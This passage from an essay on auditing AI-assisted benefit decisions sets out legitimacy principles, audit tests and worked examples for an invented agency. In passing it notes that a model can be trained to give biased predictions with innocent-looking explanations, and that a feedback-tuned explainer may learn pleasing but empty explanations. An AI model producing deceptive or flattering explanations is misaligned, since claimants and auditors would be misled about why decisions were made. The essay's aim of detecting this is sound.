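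In the benefit claim, the system would show the claimant that the gap in her records had raised her score. She would reply that her clinic never sent the files. The officer would correct the record and run the model again. If thirty claimants from the same clinic gave the same reply, the system would send the pattern to a manager with the power to stop the model counting those gaps. This step is the most attractive part of the idea because individual appeals rarely reveal that a problem is shared.

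Herrera and colleagues describe their article as a position paper without an empirical evaluation, so nobody yet knows whether the loop works. They say the loop can't reduce harm on its own, but that it makes harms easier to detect, decisions easier to contest, and the transfer of responsibility more practical.

The proposed co-explainer needs particular care because it adapts its explanations to people's feedback and to changes in their trust. If the feedback is a satisfaction rating, the system may learn to produce explanations that people like, and the experiments with empty explanations show that people can like explanations that tell them nothing. Updates also make old decisions harder to review, unless the agency stores the model version and explanation used at the time. It would be safer to let feedback correct the facts on file at once, but require a person to approve any change to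 the model or to how it produces explanations.

The loop also needs a manager to act on the patterns the software sends, and only a rule can give that manager the power and a reason to act.

### Authority that people recognise

The three principles in Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* deal mostly with this end of the problem, despite being called principles. Integration means that bodies the public already accepts as authoritative should make the rules for AI systems, so that people can see who wrote them. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people already know and find credible. Contestation guarantees accessible ways to object, a credible and impartial review, and effective redress.

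For the benefit agency, integration would mean that a minister or parliament approved the refusal threshold of 60 through an ordinary public procedure, rather than a supplier setting it when installing the software. The claimant could then find out who was responsible for the threshold, which neither a good log nor a co-explainer would ensure. Familiarity would mean a letter that looks like other benefit decisions, with the rule, the facts and the reason in the usual places.

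Familiarity is the riskiest of the three, because the false letter about the claimant's earnings was familiar too. People recognise a conventional refusal letter as an official decision whether or not an official made it, so the public can come to accept a decision that nobody really took. The letter should therefore say, in the same ordinary language, that a model scored the claim and what the officer did with the score.

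Contestation, in his account, includes published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct the rules as well as the outcomes. Most appeal systems provide less. A tribunal that finds in the claimant's favour can order the agency to pay her, but it usually can't change how the model treats gaps in medical records. Unless someone at the agency is required to report the ruling to the people who run the model, the next claimant from the same clinic will get the same score and have to win the same appeal.

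## Tests an auditor can apply

An auditor can pull any file and run the model on it, including the files of claimants who gave up and never brought their refusals to a tribunal. An audit here means a planned examination of the system and the people who use it, against criteria fixed beforehand, by someone with no stake in the result. According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, an auditing system must define the scope, the auditor's access, the criteria, the form of the report, the corrective action and how much to disclose. Scope matters most in a shared decision, because an auditor whose contract covers only the model will never watch an officer use it.

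In the table, "established" means researchers or auditors already use the method. "Proposed" means the test combines existing ideas in a way that nobody seems to have validated for shared decisions.

| Requirement | Question | Evidence to request | Test | What failure looks like | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the stated reason describe what moved the score? | Stored inputs, model version, settings of the explanation method | Rerun the model, mask the stated reason, then change the reference population | The score barely moves without the stated reason, or another reason comes first | Rerunning and masking established, population check proposed |
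| Justification | Do the stated reasons meet the governing rule? | Letters, files, the rules in force at the time | Reviewers who haven't seen the score match each letter to a rule | The letter cites a score or an input but no rule | Proposed |
| Verifiability | Can officers catch wrong advice? | Closed files with agreed answers | Plant wrong recommendations and compare officers with and without explanations | Officers accept wrong advice more often with explanations | Rates established in research, use in offices proposed |
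| Contestability | Can a person with a good case get a reversal? | Appeals, replies, dates, payments | Follow a sample of appeals to payment and re-decide refusals nobody appealed | Replies ignore the evidence, or winners go unpaid | Sampling files established, failure codes proposed |
| Answerability | Can a named person account for the decision and correct it? | Logs, approvals, job descriptions | Ask who decided and who set the rule, then follow one known fault to whoever can fix it | Nobody approved the threshold, or nobody heard of the fault | Proposed |

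Established tests are not necessarily settled, since Raees and Papangelis found no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. The deletion test, also called masking, removes the inputs that an explanation names. Stumpf, Teso and Daly point out in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, that masking the most important features works only for explanations that rank features. A written rationale therefore needs a different test.

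### What existing instruments cover

NIST, the US standards institute, published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued technical specification TS 6254 in September 2025. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. Academics also continue to publish lists. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) sets out technical and legal requirements, and *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues) cuts an earlier list of 17 properties to six.

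| Instrument | Covers | Omits |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Reasons for outputs, explanations that users understand, accuracy about the system's process, and operating only within the system's limits | A way to object, and who answers for the output |
| ISO/IEC | Aims of users, auditors, affected people and others, and methods across a system's life | A clause on appeals or redress |
| UK guidance | Six kinds of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, impact | A measure of what staff do with an explanation |
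| Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, technical list | Complexity, fidelity, accuracy, robustness, and whether fidelity is equal across groups | Appeals, and who answers |
| Krutský and colleagues | Faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability, actionability, scalability | A process for objections, which they assign to the wider system |

NIST's principle of explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness, and NIST doesn't appear to have replaced the 2021 document that sets it out. The two drafts in NIST's pilot project on AI standards cover documentation and testing. In August 2026 NIST released another draft, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. An agency could use it to plan an audit, but would still have to decide what a good explanation is.

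The ISO/IEC definitions need care because an explanation can express either a "rationale" or a "justification". A rationale gives the causes that affected the system's decision. A justification gives information sufficient to choose that decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that affected it. So if the gap in a claimant's records drove her score and a colleague later found that her earnings broke a rule, a letter citing only the earnings could qualify as an explanation. The document also allows explanations for end users to prioritize comprehension and what the person can control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That may suit someone seeking recourse, but it could lead a claimant whose record is wrong to fix the wrong thing. Finally, the document defines a "decision" as something the AI system produces, so it has no term for what the officer decides.

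Krutský and colleagues call an explanation verifiable if someone can compare it with prior expert knowledge, and they make verifiability a priority for auditors. The comparison can expose a model that relies on an absurd word or a patch of bone, but it can't confirm a recommendation, because a model may cite recognized medical signs and still be wrong about the patient.

Fidelity is easier to define. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues describe a common measure, the share of cases in which the explanation's prediction matches the model's. If the simple rule "refuse anyone with a gap" agrees with the benefit model on 90 of 100 claims, its fidelity is 0.9. They cite research that found fidelity differed between groups, so any audit should measure it for each group. A rule with a fidelity of 0.95 for claimants under 50 and 0.75 for older ones gives the older group less accurate letters, and an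 overall figure near 0.9 would hide the difference.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act's demands. It considers only the algorithms, because presentation varies between organisations. A method could therefore rank first even if an organisation presents its explanations in a letter that nobody can use.

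The seminar disagrees with the table of tests on whether human performance and reliance matter to an audit. Stumpf and colleagues say that auditors need to understand the system and to have explanations that are faithful, stable and cover many cases, but that human performance and reliance "are not relevant". That makes sense if the auditor is checking what a model can do. In a shared decision, the officer is part of the safeguard the agency claims to have, so an audit that ignores her leaves that safeguard untested. They also list the auditor's self-reported trust among the important measures. It's hard to see why, since trust ratings have tracked the quality of explanations poorly in experiments.

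### The benefit letters

Suppose the agency in the invented benefit claim example refuses 5,000 claims a year. The auditor draws 200 refusals at random and asks for the letter, file and log for each, along with the version of the model that scored the claim. The auditor also asks what each explanation can't show. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a card that presents an explanation together with its limitations. Here a card could state the reference population and how the method fills in unknown inputs.

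The auditor reruns the model first. If the stored inputs don't reproduce the claimant's score of 80, he can't test her letter any further, and the mismatch is a finding.

Then he masks the stated reason. Replacing either the gap or the earnings with typical values lowers the average score to 60 or less, too low for a recommendation of refusal, whichever population the agency used. A letter that cites either one therefore passes the test. He can use masking to detect an invented reason, but not to choose between two real ones.

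When he changes the reference population from all claimants to paid claimants, the earnings replace the gap as the main reason. The main reason stated in her letter therefore depends on a choice she never hears about, though this doesn't make the letter false.

Suppose the main reason changes in 46 of the 200 letters, or 23%. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 17% and 29%. The auditor should divide the 46 letters into two groups. In 16 of them, the letter names both inputs and only their order changes, which hardly matters to the claimant. The other 30 name one input and omit another whose correction alone would have prevented the recommendation. Those 30 claimants may not have known what to correct, so the agency should write to them again.

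Comparing letters with the governing rule requires knowledge of benefit law rather than of models. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical explanations don't give credit applicants knowledge they can act on, and reports that tax lawyers found the output of technical methods completely unlike the explanations they normally work with. Two reviewers who haven't seen the scores could look in each letter for the condition of entitlement it relies on, then check the file for the facts.

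Suppose the rules bar people who earn above a set limit, and let officers refuse a claim for missing evidence only after asking for it and waiting 28 days. The claimant's part-time earnings are under the limit, and nobody asked her for the missing records. Her earnings and the missing records may both help predict which claims fail, but neither is a ground for refusing hers. A letter that accurately stated how much each contributed to the prediction would pass every test of faithfulness and also show that the refusal was unjustified.

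| What the reviewers find | Letters |
|---|---|
| The letter cites a rule, and the file supports it | 128 |
| The letter cites an input or a score but no rule | 41 |
| The letter cites a rule, but the file contradicts it or a required step is missing | 31 |

So 72 of the 200 letters fail. Some of those claimants won't be entitled to the benefit on any reading of the rule, and the agency has to reopen the files to find out which. The reviewers should also report how often they disagreed. If they disagreed about 60 letters, the rule may be too vague to apply well in any letter.

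### Officers and planted errors

To test the officers, the auditor takes closed files for which a panel has already agreed on the right answer and attaches a wrong recommendation to some of them. Officers record a first answer, see the model's recommendation, and decide again. One group also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer first wrong, model right: she switches | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
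| Officer first right, model wrong: she holds firm | 22 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Correct-switch rate | 60% | 70% |
| Correct-hold rate | 55% | 40% |
| Right final answers in these cases | 82 of 140 | 86 of 140 |

The agency could truthfully announce that explanations raised the number of right answers from 82 to 86. But officers with explanations switched to the model's answer 10 percentage points more often when it was right and 15 points more often when it was wrong. The explanations made them more persuadable but no better at telling good advice from bad. At these rates, explanations would reduce the number of right answers if the model were right in fewer than 60% of the disagreements. Here it was right in 71%.

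The total also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose the ten extra right answers all prevented payments to people who weren't entitled, and the six extra wrong ones were all refusals of people who were. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful payment should then prefer not to show explanations.

A careful auditor would hesitate to report any of this as a finding. With so few cases, the change in the correct-switch rate could be anywhere from −3 to +23 points, and the change in the correct-hold rate anywhere from −37 to +7 points. To reliably detect a 15-point fall in the hold rate, the auditor would need about 170 cases per group in which the officer is initially right and the model is wrong.

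This takes many files, because planted errors must be rare enough for officers to keep taking the system seriously. For a study in which doctors correct an image classifier, Stumpf and colleagues advise three mistakes in 20 images, since more would quickly damage users' trust. At that rate, 170 wrong recommendations take at least 1,130 files in each group. Forty officers could review 28 files each in about a day. An agency that makes thousands of decisions a year can manage this, but a small hospital department probably can't and would have to pool its results with others.

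The test also changes how officers work. They may look harder if they know they are in a trial, and deciding before seeing the recommendation is itself a form of cognitive forcing. The auditor could add a third group that sees the recommendation from the start, as in normal work. He couldn't calculate the two rates for that group, but he could count how many planted errors it missed.

### Following appeals to the end

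The auditor takes 60 appeals and follows each one until the claimant has her money or a proper answer. This differs from the agency's usual report, which counts how many appeals it answered on time. The auditor can label any failures using Stewart's five ways in which a challenge can fail.

| What happened | Appeals | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant disputed a reason that hadn't affected her score | 9 | She didn't know the real reason |
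| She asked for her file and never got it | 8 | She had nothing to test the reason with |
| She had no reply by the deadline | 6 | No working forum |
| The reply ignored the evidence she sent | 7 | No standard for judging it |
| The agency rejected the appeal and answered her evidence | 12 | None |
| The agency reversed the refusal and paid her | 14 | None |
| The agency reversed the refusal, but hadn't paid three months later | 4 | No remedy |

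The agency can report that it answered 54 of 60 appeals on time (90%), but the process worked properly in 26 of the 60 (43%).

The 18 reversals are hard to interpret alone. A high reversal rate may mean that appeals work or that first decisions are bad, and a low rate may mean that officers are careful or that reviewers back their colleagues. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to check refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose 300 of the 5,000 people refused each year appeal. The auditor picks 60 of the other 4,700 at random, and a panel that hasn't seen the score or the letter decides their cases again. If the panel finds that six were wrongly refused, about 470 people a year lose a benefit they are entitled to without appealing. The sample is small, so the real number could be roughly 220 to 940.

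This test suits benefit decisions better than loan decisions, because a benefit panel can check the facts with the clinic. Stumpf and colleagues note that nobody learns whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid, so a lender's auditor has no right answer to compare with.

To test answerability, the auditor picks 20 refusals and asks who made each decision, who approved the rule behind it, and what record the officer made at the time. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes systems in which people can override an output from systems in which nothing happens until a person decides. An agency's policy may describe the second kind when in practice it runs the first. If the log shows that an officer confirmed a refusal 40 seconds after opening a 60-page file, she probably didn't judge the case herself, even though the system required her signature. The paper also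 requires the record to show the reasoning as it occurred, so an account the officer writes when the auditor asks doesn't count.

Suppose all 20 officers can be named, but the threshold of 60 is the setting the supplier installed, and nobody at the agency ever approved it. The auditor then takes one fault that officers already know about, the clinic that doesn't send its files, and checks when somebody with power over the model heard of it. If nobody with that power ever did, the agency fails the test.

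### Minimums and trade-offs

Stumpf and colleagues say that designers can rarely optimise every criterion at once and must set priorities for each context. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues would decide case by case how to formulate each property and which properties to add or drop. This seems right for the technical properties, because a shorter explanation is easier to read but less complete, and a nurse and an engineer need different balances between readability and completeness.

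Each of the five requirements needs a minimum, and an agency should trade one for another only above those minimums. Suppose an agency scored itself out of ten on each requirement and published the average. A friendly letter that gives a false reason, with a quick appeal and a named officer, could score 0 on faithfulness and 10 on the other four, for an average of 8. Yet the claimant would appeal against the wrong reason, the reviewer would check the wrong rule, and the officer would answer for something that didn't happen.

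Verifiability is hard to require of a prognosis, because nobody can check one at the bedside. An auditor can then accept a validation record, stated limits and monitoring as the minimum, provided the hospital shows that checking is impossible. Reversal can also be impossible, for instance after an operation, and compensation then has to partly substitute for it. Answerability seems to have no acceptable substitute.

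Above the minimum, the effort put into explanations can increase with the stakes. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework that adapts American risk guidance to Canadian law, calls for basic explanations at the lowest of four impact levels, detailed ones at the middle two and real-time ones at the highest. At the top two levels, the system should produce explanations automatically rather than on request. This is a good rule for benefits decisions, because the people with the most to lose are often the least able to request an explanation.

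Someone still has to decide how many failures are too many. Laws mostly impose duties without numbers, and regulators can withdraw the details. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that on 12 May 2025 the US consumer finance bureau withdrew its circulars on credit decisions made with AI, although lenders' statutory duty to give reasons remained. Colorado re-enacted its AI law in May 2026 and will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027. Neither law specifies whether an audit should be passed if 30 of 200 letters are incomplete.

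The agency shouldn't choose the figure, because it has a stake in the result, and neither should a supplier or an auditor whom the agency pays. How much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment is a political question, which a legislature or regulator should answer in public, after hearing from claimants and before anyone has seen the results. Some thresholds don't require an answer to that question. For example, "Explanations must not lower the correct-hold rate" can be applied without deciding how high the rate should be, but testing it requires a trial large enough to detect a fall.

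### What a passed audit leaves open

An audit can estimate how often refusals are wrong without showing which refusals outside its sample are wrong. If the panel finds that one unappealed refusal in ten is wrong, each of the 4,640 claimants outside the sample knows only that hers might be. Stewart makes the same point about algorithmic auditing in general, and New York's published impact ratios have this weakness too. An agency can reduce this problem by committing beforehand to review every similar refusal if the error rate exceeds a set level. Without that commitment, the audit gets money only to wrongly refused claimants whose files the auditor happened to draw.

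Auditors rarely have full access to a model. A supplier may withhold it and only answer queries, with an explanation for each answer. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that an outside auditor, or a group of users pooling their results, can then check whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. However, this can take an extremely large number of queries, especially when the model has many inputs.

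Explanations are hard to check when they are very local. If an explanation claims to hold only for people almost identical to the claimant, only a decision about such a person can contradict it. An auditor may find dozens of these people when the model uses two inputs, but may find none when it uses 200. In that case, a supplier could make up every explanation without any contradiction appearing. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that, for complex models, giving people a prediction and an explanation may not be enough, because they can't verify that the explanation isn't invented.

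Cryptography solves part of this. *ExpProof* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. A supplier could prove that it used the same model for everyone and computed each explanation correctly, while keeping the model confidential. But the proof doesn't show that the model is sound. A developer can train a model to make biased predictions and yield innocent-looking explanations, and the proof would still confirm that the explanations came from that model. To catch this, an auditor needs either proof of how the developer trained the model or a direct comparison of outcomes across groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states more generally that post-hoc explanation methods "cannot certify fairness".

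A public agency has less excuse than a private firm for giving its auditor only partial access, because it can refuse to buy a system that the auditor may not inspect in full. It should insist on full access before signing the contract.

Models also change after the audit. If the supplier retrains the benefit model in June, the March findings apply to a version no longer in use. The agency could keep 100 test files, rerun them after every update, and require a new audit if the recommendation or the main reason changes in more than a few. This catches changes in the model but not in the officers, who may check less after a year of working with it, so the test with planted errors also needs repeating.

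Stumpf and colleagues observe that some audits are scheduled and others happen only after something has gone wrong, and that affected people usually have no part in the second kind because they never realised the system had harmed them or had no means to challenge it. An agency could invite claimants' advisers to suggest which files to audit, since advisers would have known about the clinic long before a random sample turned it up.

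The last risk arises when a system passes its audit. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri warns that good procedures can become ceremony, such as "appeals that never change outcomes", and the same can happen to audits. Suppose the agency commissions only the masking test, passes it, and prints "independently audited" on every refusal letter. Claimants will reasonably take this to mean that somebody checked decisions like theirs, and fewer may appeal. Officers may also become less careful, which would make the system worse on the measure the agency left out.

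The auditor can prevent some of this by publishing the audit's scope on the first page, including the tests that the agency declined, and by reporting counts instead of issuing a certificate. The agency can help by publishing what it corrected and by when. A statement such as "In 72 of 200 letters we cited no rule or misapplied one, and we have reopened those claims" would embarrass the agency, but a claimant who read it would learn that it may be worth asking about her own claim.
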